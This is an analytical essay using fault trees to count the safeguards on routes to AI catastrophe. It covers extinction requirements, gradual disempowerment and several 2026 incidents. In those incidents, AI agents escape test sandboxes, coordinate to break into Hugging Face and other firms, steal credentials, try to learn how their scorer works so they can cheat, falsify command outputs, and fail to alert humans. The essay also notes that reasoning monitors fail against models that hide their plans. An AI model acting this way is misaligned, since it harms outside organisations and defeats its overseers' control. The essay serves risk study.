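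The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly even after an invention works. This slow adoption would give people time to find a system's faults in minor uses before relying on it for anything critical. In a fault tree, the delay adds a barrier between building a dangerous system and giving it power.

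Slow adoption protects against some routes better than others. It helps where an AI can do great harm only after people have put it in charge of power grids or weapons. It helps much less where an AI escapes from its developer, because that can happen before hospitals and law firms adopt it. Adoption can also be slow on average while a few powerful organisations move fast, as governments seem to be doing in defence.

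### Six barriers in a row

The fullest recent list of what would have to go wrong comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* For a misaligned system acting on its own, they set out six barriers that might fail in turn:

1. Alignment: the system does not respect its designers' goals or limits.
2. Evaluation: tests miss a dangerous ability, or people misunderstand the results.
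3. Containment: the system has a channel through which it can affect the outside world on a large scale.
4. Governance: companies and regulators allow a deployment they should have prevented.
5. Intervention: nobody stops the harm in time.
6. Preservation or recovery: the survivors cannot keep or rebuild what a human future requires.

Containment can fail without an escape. An operator may give a system broad access for convenience, or a user may act on what a text-only system writes. Governance can fail while every institution is still working, for example when a company recognises a risk but deploys anyway because it expects its competitors to.

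Intervention depends heavily on preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. They concluded that success would depend on what they had built before the crisis, and their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Without these, the intervention barrier may have failed before the emergency begins.

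Six barriers do not necessarily give a cut set of order six. Sienicki and Sienicki call their sequence illustrative and say that some routes bypass some of the barriers. They also note that evaluation may correctly identify a danger while governance still fails to prevent deployment. This has a consequence for the tree. If a dangerous system is stopped only when testers find the problem and somebody then acts on their findings, the two barriers work as one, and the failure of either is enough to let the system through:

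Catastrophe = alignment fails AND (evaluation fails OR governance fails) AND containment fails AND intervention fails AND recovery fails

This tree has two minimal cut sets, each with five failures. If each barrier independently has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is 0.0064%. With the OR gate, it is 0.0576%, nine times higher. Governance would count as a separate barrier only if it could stop a system without a warning from the testers, for example by banning all systems above a certain size.

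Other routes need fewer separate failures. When a person uses AI to attack others, alignment does not have to fail, because the system may be following its instructions exactly. The attacker's intention replaces the alignment failure in the cut set, but some people already want to cause mass harm, so only four failures still have to happen. Four are also needed when a misaligned system hides its goals well enough to pass every test, because the misalignment itself causes evaluation to fail. If the system is capable enough, it might defeat all the remaining barriers too.

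Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against assuming that the layers are independent, and they decline to multiply failure rates or give a probability of extinction. The list is therefore good evidence that several barriers could exist, but not that any of them is strong.

Developers can add barriers deliberately. One way to plan them is through a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. These correspond to A, C and M in the small tree, so the proposal is in effect a plan to keep that route at order three. For the plan to work, developers would also have to rule out common causes, such as the software flaw D that disabled both containment and monitoring.

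### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

The strongest evidence that catastrophe needs several separate failures concerns extinction specifically. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a RAND study he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

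The three researchers considered how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

| Threat | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population |
| Diseases | Extinction is plausible, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places, but industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave none |

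Extinction goes much further than other disasters. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people, for example, would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked even one. It would have to have extinction as a goal and control the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. The team also found that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

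In a fault tree, these four requirements form an AND gate, but most are properties of one AI, so they differ from four independent safeguards. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. If the same training produces persuasion, planning and technical skill, a single project might meet most of the requirements. Human defences would still matter, because the AI would have to gain control of factories or laboratories and avoid discovery long enough to use them.

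The requirement that an AI aim for extinction is questionable. Bensinger and Omohundro expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of acquiring resources. An AI that covered the planet with power stations and computers, for example, could eventually leave people nowhere to live. Without this requirement, three would remain. The study's answer about what an AI could do with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change would not change, but it would not cover an AI that changed the Earth in some other way.

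The fourth requirement addresses a gap in the idea that a self-destructive AI could cause extinction without dominating the world. If such an AI stopped working before everyone was dead, the survivors would have no enemy left and might recover. So it would have to kill everyone in its first attack or leave behind something that kept killing, such as a permanently uninhabitable climate.

### The order depends on the endpoint

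If humanity goes extinct, it also permanently loses control of the future, so any set of failures sufficient for extinction is also sufficient for permanent loss of control. The reverse is not true, since an AI could rule over people without killing them. The minimum number of failures needed for permanent loss of control is therefore no higher than the minimum needed for extinction, and may be lower.

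This limits what the RAND study can show about catastrophe in the broader sense. An AI that wanted power would not need to reach every isolated village or make the planet uninhabitable. Carlsmith observes that it could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services. He also considers a system that has learned not to harm people directly but still seeks power in other ways. Neither case need involve any of the three threats Vermeer's team examined.

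Carlsmith's argument ends in permanent human disempowerment, so an argument about extinction would need a seventh premise, that the disempowered humans die out. If that premise had a 50% chance of being true, the product of the probabilities would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. The order would rise by one, although the AI would be no easier to control.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. They insist that evidence for one is not evidence for another. Severe disruption need not lead to collapse, and collapse need not lead to extinction. They also separate the routes that pass through a global disaster from those that do not. Let c be the probability of such a disaster, q the probability that humanity then avoids all three endpoints, and g the probability of reaching an endpoint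 without any global disaster. The total risk is:

c(1 − q) + g

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10%, q is 90% and g is 2%. The total is then 3%. Better preparations for recovery might raise q to 99%, which would reduce the first part, c(1 − q), from 1% to 0.1%. But g would stay the same, so the total would still be 2.1%. Food stores and isolated refuges can prevent a disaster from becoming an extinction, but they are little help when people have enough food and no way to regain control.

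Permanence can still add a requirement to the routes that end in loss of control. If humans lose control for a year and then regain it, that is not a catastrophe in this sense, so something must also prevent them from recovering. After a natural disaster or an AI breakdown, whatever prevented recovery would be a separate failure. But if a misaligned AI is still running and is acting to keep its power, the same abilities that defeated human intervention would help it defeat any later rebellion, and the last two of the six barriers would fail together.

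## How many safeguards failed in the AI incidents of 2026?

In each of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, three or four safeguards failed or were missing. Some failed for a shared reason, and others were missing before the incident began, so the count may favour the optimists less than it seems to.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so each needs its own fault tree with a local top event, such as "an AI agent gets into a company's systems without permission". Only safeguards that could have prevented that event count towards the order. Safeguards that limited the damage afterwards belong on the right-hand side of a bowtie diagram.

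### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, each requiring an AI agent to exploit a specific flaw in a program. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

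Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

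The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

For the agents to get into Hugging Face's systems, four things had to go wrong:

1. Alignment: the agents went beyond their task, although many of them noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope.
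2. Containment: they reached the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes.
3. Monitoring and response: OpenAI did not stop them in time.
4. Hugging Face's defences: users had left credentials exposed online, and the platform had security flaws of its own.

If any one of these safeguards had worked, the agents would not have got in, so the four failures form a minimal cut set of order four. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. The count excludes this because it was a condition of the test rather than a failure.

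OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents through monitoring and response. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator access to the software service. They rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

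Detection therefore worked at least twice before the attack, but the response failed. Detection and response count as one barrier, as do evaluation and governance in Sienicki and Sienicki's list.

The monitoring and alignment failures were not independent, because the missed warnings also made the alignment failure more likely. While an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available, OpenAI trained the agents that later set up the July board. Training sometimes rewarded agents for bypassing restrictions, and OpenAI found that agents probed the infrastructure around them more often as one training run went on.

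OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. All three may have been necessary, but they do not seem to have been rare in OpenAI's research environment, in which case needing all three would have added little protection. Agents in other workloads had exchanged messages and reached the internet in May. The impossible tasks were part of the test, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent.

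It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible. But METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. METR does not know why. Hugging Face's lockout counts as a barrier, although the attack was by then much smaller than it had been on 11 July. The agents' unexplained stop does not count under Andrews and Lunt's rule to assume no miracles.

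OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through a separate incident. On 19 July its monitoring tool flagged activity in OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where agents were again gaining access they should not have had. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of a host machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Some of them started with an advantage because earlier agents had left stolen key material where others could read it.

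In this case the alert worked but the response was too slow. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to administrator access in several clusters, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

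### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

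In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. This happened in four runs. In each, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had noted earlier that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

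In the last incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded the company was real.

Anthropic names several safeguards that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time. The organisations could also have been better protected, since the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The misconfiguration would therefore not be enough by itself in a simple fault tree, which would have one cut set of four conditions that must occur together: the internet connection is open, the model proceeds with the attack, nobody is monitoring it, and the target is poorly protected.

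However, the misunderstanding contributed to two of these failures by leaving the connection open and making the instructions false. A model that believes everything around it is simulated has little reason to hold back. If we count the misunderstanding once, as a common cause, the order falls to three. But false instructions do not fully explain the models' behaviour, because Opus 4.7 continued after realising the target was real, while the research model stopped.

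The other two members of the set were already in place. Real-time monitoring was missing, and some organisation on the internet will always have weak security. If, for illustration, each of the 9,000 targets in the last incident had a 0.1% chance of being easy to break into, the chance that at least one was would be about 99.99%. A target's defences are a much weaker barrier when the attacker can choose from thousands of targets than when it is trying to get something from a particular one, as the agents were with Hugging Face.

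These incidents had an order of three or four by design, but the order given present conditions was close to one, because no other safeguard had to fail after the misunderstanding. Even so, an open connection did not always lead to a break-in, because the model also had to look for a real target. In two of the three incidents, it did so after failing to reach the fictional target. OpenAI's agents were also often looking for a way around a task they could not complete. Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection, so we can't calculate how often the misconfiguration led to a break-in.

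### The incidents compared

| Incident | Local top event | Safeguards that failed or were missing | Safeguards that held | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | Alignment, containment, monitoring and response, Hugging Face's defences | Hugging Face's detection and lockout | 4 |
| OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | Agents take control of OpenAI's research servers | Alignment, containment, speed of response | The alert and the eventual shutdown | 3 |
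| Company with the same name | Claude Opus 4.7 gets into a real company's systems | Offline environment, the model's restraint, monitoring, the company's defences | None reported | 4, or 3 if the misunderstanding counts once |
| Malicious package | Claude Mythos 5's code runs on outsiders' computers | Offline environment, the model's restraint, monitoring, outsiders' checks on new packages | The registry's automatic removal of the package | 4, or 3 if the misunderstanding counts once |
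| Scan of 9,000 targets | A research model gets into a real company's application | Offline environment, the model's early restraint, monitoring, the company's defences | The model's decision to stop | 4, or 3 if the misunderstanding counts once |

Nearly all the safeguards that held acted after the top event, the break-in, so they could only limit the harm. Two of them, Hugging Face's lockout and the registry's removal of the package, came from outside organizations, whose safeguards are less likely to share a flaw with the developer's own.

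Three other incidents are harder to assign an order. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but a safeguard outside the test environment again held when a human maintainer rejected the malicious code. AI access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred in June, but the government did not receive a report of it until September. On 20 September, containment failed when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, but OpenAI responded successfully by stopping the run.

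### Do hundreds of copies count as hundreds of failures?

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR estimates that about 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Like NASA's identical valves, the copies could all share one defect, so the number of agents is not a count of separate safeguard failures.

An analyst should count the agents' silence as one failure. Any of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board could in principle have tried to alert a human. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would try would have been about six in a million. Yet METR found no agent that tried, and only three to six that considered it. The agents may all have had the same disposition, or all lacked an obvious way to report a problem, and either would be a common cause.

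One copy refused to join the attack because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in, so a few refusals made little difference. The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Its participation would count as a second alignment failure only if it had a different cause, but the two models may well have learned similar habits from similar training.

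The number of copies also matters for containment, because each copy is another chance to find a weakness. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. The message board let the other agents use what one had found. On 11 July, one agent discovered how to read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

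Working together also let the agents do things that one agent could not. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked, knowledge that would have been useless to an agent whose run had already ended. Isolation between agents was therefore a safeguard too, but it failed through the same software service that gave them internet access. Counting the two failures as independent would make OpenAI's containment look stronger than it was. OpenAI similarly recommends several overlapping, independent controls.

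### From incidents to catastrophe

Alignment training, containment and monitoring all failed in the attack on Hugging Face. These are the three failures in the small tree's longer route, {A, C, M}, but no catastrophe followed. For systems like these, {A, C, M} is therefore not a complete cut set. A catastrophe would also require a system that could cause one and had goals that led it to do so. These agents' goal was to pass a test. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

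A catastrophe would not necessarily require more than four failures. Part of what it would require beyond these incidents is greater AI capability, which developers are trying to build, and the safeguards that stopped these agents might all fail together against a much stronger system.

The incidents are also a biased sample, because people learn about an incident only if something went far enough wrong and somebody noticed. Suppose agents try two kinds of route 1,000 times each, one with two barriers and the other with four, and each barrier independently fails 20% of the time. About 40 attempts would succeed on the shorter route, but only one or two on the longer one. Almost all the completed incidents would then involve two failed barriers, even though agents tried both kinds of route equally often. Undetected incidents would bias the sample further. Both of the organisations that Anthropic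 managed to reach did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

The UK tests found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about 0.004%. These figures measure different events under different conditions, so neither gives the chance that an AI agent will do the same in ordinary use.

Most of the evidence about which safeguards failed comes from the developers. METR was free to publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI set the dates it could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR's investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

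The two accounts also seem to conflict over whether tampering affected the records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found false command outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, although these cases were small and obvious tests. If agents could falsify records on a larger scale, they could make both monitoring and any later count of failed safeguards less reliable. The Decoder reports that METR has called for deeper independent investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and might take weeks or months.

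Claims that a safeguard would have worked need similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for, and the same monitor would be much less useful against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

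## Can catastrophe happen without any decisive event?

Each of the 2026 break-ins happened at a particular time, and so would the takeovers in the fault trees described earlier. But AI might also end human control through many smaller changes, none decisive by itself.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. An irreversible collapse of civilisation therefore counts even if people survive it. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions weakens society until a further shock causes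 an irreversible collapse.

Her main example takes place in 2040. Deepfakes and persuasive AI assistants have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into networked household devices to steal people's identities, and networks of hijacked devices flood power grids with disruptive traffic. Private laboratories with little expertise in synthetic biology or chemistry use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who no longer trust them or speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, regional conflicts grow into wars, and countries are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.

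A healthier society might survive the same blackout. In the scenario, AI-driven trading had already made the markets unstable, and disinformation had divided the people whom governments were trying to calm. These earlier harms had weakened protections that might have contained the shock. They also contributed to the shock itself, because the cyberattack was the culmination of security problems that had been building up for years.

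One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the world wouldn't recover, as it did from the pandemic.

### Fragility that nobody notices

Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics calls this kind of danger aggregative risk and compares it mainly to financial crises. No single bank is powerful enough to cause one. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced their cash reserves. While reserves were high enough, a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its trouble didn't spread or lead to stricter rules. Once reserves fell below a certain level, a shock that the system would previously have absorbed could cause a crisis.

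Small accidents may not warn people in time. A failed takeover attempt is visible, but a system that is losing its resilience may look healthy until it reaches the tipping point. Central banks use stress tests to estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks societies need similar ways to measure their vulnerability to AI, though she says researchers still have to develop them.

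Vredenburgh is responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who list four ways humanity could survive: technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban it, powerful AIs have safe goals, or safety measures work perfectly. In their model any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail, which gives a cut set of order four. Vredenburgh objects that a technical limit would not remove aggregative risk, because weaker systems in widespread use could still make institutions fragile. If she is right, the tree has at least one more route to catastrophe.

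### Any three of ten

Fault trees can represent accumulation with a k-out-of-n gate. The event above the gate occurs once any k of the n events below it have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could cause ten serious disruptions to society, and that any three of them would lead to a permanent collapse. The number of minimal cut sets is the number of ways to choose three events from ten:

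(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

Each of the 120 cut sets has order three, meaning it contains three disruptions, so no single disruption is enough to cause catastrophe. But after two have happened, any one of the remaining eight will complete a cut set, so the order given present conditions has fallen from three to one.

This is how a final trigger can look like the only cause. If the third disruption is a cyberattack, people will probably say that the cyberattack destroyed civilisation. The cyberattack was a cause, but the collapse also required the two earlier disruptions. If one of those had come last, people would have blamed it instead.

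If each of ten disruptions independently has a 10% chance of happening, the probability that at least three happen is about 7%. Once two have happened, the probability of at least one more is 57%. Kasirzadeh expects the harms to reinforce each other. If the first two raised the chance of each remaining disruption to 30%, that probability would be 94%.

Prevention is also harder than the order suggests. To be certain of avoiding collapse, people would have to prevent eight of the ten disruptions. Any eight would do, but a government that prevented only the seven most alarming ones would leave three, enough to cause collapse.

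The gate simplifies Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which the background harms and the final shock have different roles. She does not say how many of her five kinds of harm are necessary. If any three of them would make society fragile enough for a shock to destroy it, there would be ten minimal cut sets, each containing three harms and the shock. The gate also leaves out repair, although Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. If people repaired one of the two disruptions in the example above, catastrophe would require two more disruptions instead of one.

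### When one failure spreads

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that technology in general can make the world fragile. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the world will become more fragile until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

His simplest model is a system that stops if any of its components fails. If N components fail independently with probabilities F₁ to Fₙ (n = N), then:

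P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

Manheim gives the example of an old family farm, which needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the farm would have had about a 3% chance of failing. A system with a hundred such components would have a 63% chance. Every component in this model is a first-order cut set, meaning that its failure alone is enough to make the whole system fail.

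Real farms were safer than those in the model, because a farmer could often borrow from the neighbours. But modern farms rely on satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and when one of these fails, it may fail for the neighbours too.

Manheim gives three preconditions for fragility to cause a collapse:

1. People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
2. Failures are so rare that, before one happens, technology becomes far too complex to maintain or replace.
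3. Failures spread from one system to the next, or many systems depend on a single point of failure.

The second condition means that moderate spending on reliability could increase the danger. It prevents the small failures that would have revealed a weakness, and people keep building more complicated systems on top of the weakness.

An example of the third condition comes from the car industry. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. A fault tree that listed only the suppliers would have shown several separate failures, but the factory's shutdown was their common cause.

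Whether such a failure is first-order depends on what other conditions it needs to spread. Closing the factory was enough to interrupt the pigment supply, no matter how well everything else was working. Similarly, a component's failure would be a first-order cut set for catastrophe if it would destroy civilisation under ordinary conditions, with every backup intact. None of Manheim's examples comes close to meeting this standard.

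In other cases, one failure is enough only because fragility built up earlier. Manheim describes a dairy farm that once tracked its supplies on paper but now uses software on remote servers. If the servers fail, the farmers may not know what they have or what to order, and may be unable to feed their cows. The minimal cut set is {no paper records, servers fail}, which has order two. Once the farm stops keeping paper records, a server failure alone is enough.

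This difference matters for prevention. The farm can raise the order to two again by going back to paper records. But lost backups are often hard to restore, because people discard old equipment and skills disappear when older workers leave.

Such losses would also help explain why a collapse might be permanent, something Kasirzadeh's reply about interconnection doesn't explain. The survivors might be unable to run the complex systems or to return to the simple ones. Manheim doesn't claim to have proved that this will happen. He says the hypothesis would be false if, for example, new technologies made every critical sector more robust, and he notes that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be.

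### Losing influence without a collapse

These routes to collapse still end with a shock, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one that may not. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to create and spread them. As AI replaces people in these roles, voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. People also lose the influence they had because these systems needed them.

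A loss of human influence in one area can cause losses in others. For example, companies that depend little on human workers could use their wealth to obtain favorable laws, which could make it easier to replace more workers. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover. According to Kulveit and colleagues, many smaller shifts could add up to a loss of influence without a single transformative advance.

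People might grow richer while their share of power shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people might struggle to meet their basic needs. Either would be a catastrophe if it meant humans had permanently lost control of the future.

A gradual catastrophe could be hard to notice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a world around 2049 in which elections continue but representatives approve whatever algorithms recommend. In this scenario, governments keep responding to visible emergencies, while the slow loss of human influence gets no attention.

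Catastrophe could also begin with choices that make sense to the people making them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in individuals' use of AI, and distinguishes it from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected, because teams of humans and AIs might produce work that departs from human values but still outcompete all-human teams. Important work would then drift away from those values without anyone choosing that result.

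### The case for counting failures

The best argument that gradual disempowerment contains separate failures starts from the requirement that it be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. In a fault tree, these two conditions form a cut set of order two, and the second consists of events that can be dated. For example, a parliament might give up its power to overrule automated decisions, or an army might replace the last soldiers who could refuse an order.

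*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides the economic part of gradual loss of control into steps: AI becomes capable, organisations adopt it widely, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford to survive. This process has no single defining event, according to the paper, but its flowchart shows where people could intervene. For example, a secure income for people without jobs would block the last step.

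The steps might also provoke resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for modelling only the feedback that makes things worse. He points out that English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and that Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. The workers AI displaces may be highly skilled, which could make them better at organising. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Permanent disempowerment everywhere would then require resistance and regulation to fail in several places, which would raise the order.

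The argument identifies barriers that can be counted, but it is unclear how strong they are. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He says Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution. In that case, AI would be a common cause of both failures, because it would take away people's jobs and their ability to resist. The barriers in different countries might also fail together if economic competition forced every government to adopt the same systems.

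### The case against counting failures

The opposing argument is that a basic event either happens or does not, while human influence can shrink by any amount. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0, meaning no meaningful influence, to 1, meaning strong influence. Suppose it falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. An analyst who counts every fall of 0.1 as a failure will find nine failures, and one who counts every fall of 0.3 will find three. An analyst who counts only the moment when it reaches 0.1 will find one, but that is just the top event restated. All three are describing the same decline, and their counts differ because influence, unlike a set of pumps, has no natural units to count.

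Vredenburgh identifies a related problem in her discussion of precaution. Each decision to use one more AI system adds very little risk, and only the whole set is dangerous. The threshold is also likely to be vague, so no single decision seems to make the difference. An analyst could still draw a gate that requires 600 of 1,000 such decisions. Each minimal cut set would then have 600 members, but removing one would make almost no practical difference, so calling the set minimal would mean little.

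A simple model shows how people could lose control without any separate failures. Let h be human influence, from 0 to 1. Each year people lose a fraction a of it by handing decisions to AI. They also regain some at a rate r, but they need influence in order to regain influence. The yearly change is then:

change in h = r × h × (1 − h) − a × h

If r is 0.10 and a is 0.05, influence settles at 0.5. If a rises to 0.08, it settles at 0.2. If a reaches 0.10 or more, influence keeps falling towards zero. The result depends on whether people hand over influence faster than they can recover it. No part of the model fails, so calling the result "a failure" would only rename it. The model's threshold is invented, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the real process has one.

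The argument for counting is stronger for whatever makes the erosion irreversible than for the erosion itself, since any list of the erosion's steps would be arbitrary. Parliaments, courts, independent armies and manual backups help keep r above zero, and people can list them, protect them and notice when one is gone. If enough of them fail for r to reach zero, even very slow delegation will eventually leave people with almost no influence.

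## Does needing more failures make catastrophe less likely?

Even when analysts can count the failures on a route to catastrophe, they can't tell from the count how probable the route is. Four failures that are each nearly certain will probably all happen, while a single fatal failure may be very unlikely.

### Four layers of safety

The model that Vredenburgh criticises, in which humanity has four ways to survive, provides a good example. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat these as layers of safety:

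1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

All four layers must fail for AI to destroy humanity, so the order is four. "Destroys" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The term is narrower than catastrophe as defined here, because it excludes a future in which AI governs but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. The model covers the next few thousand years.

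The paper works through several sets of illustrative estimates. The middle columns show the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Example | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
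| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

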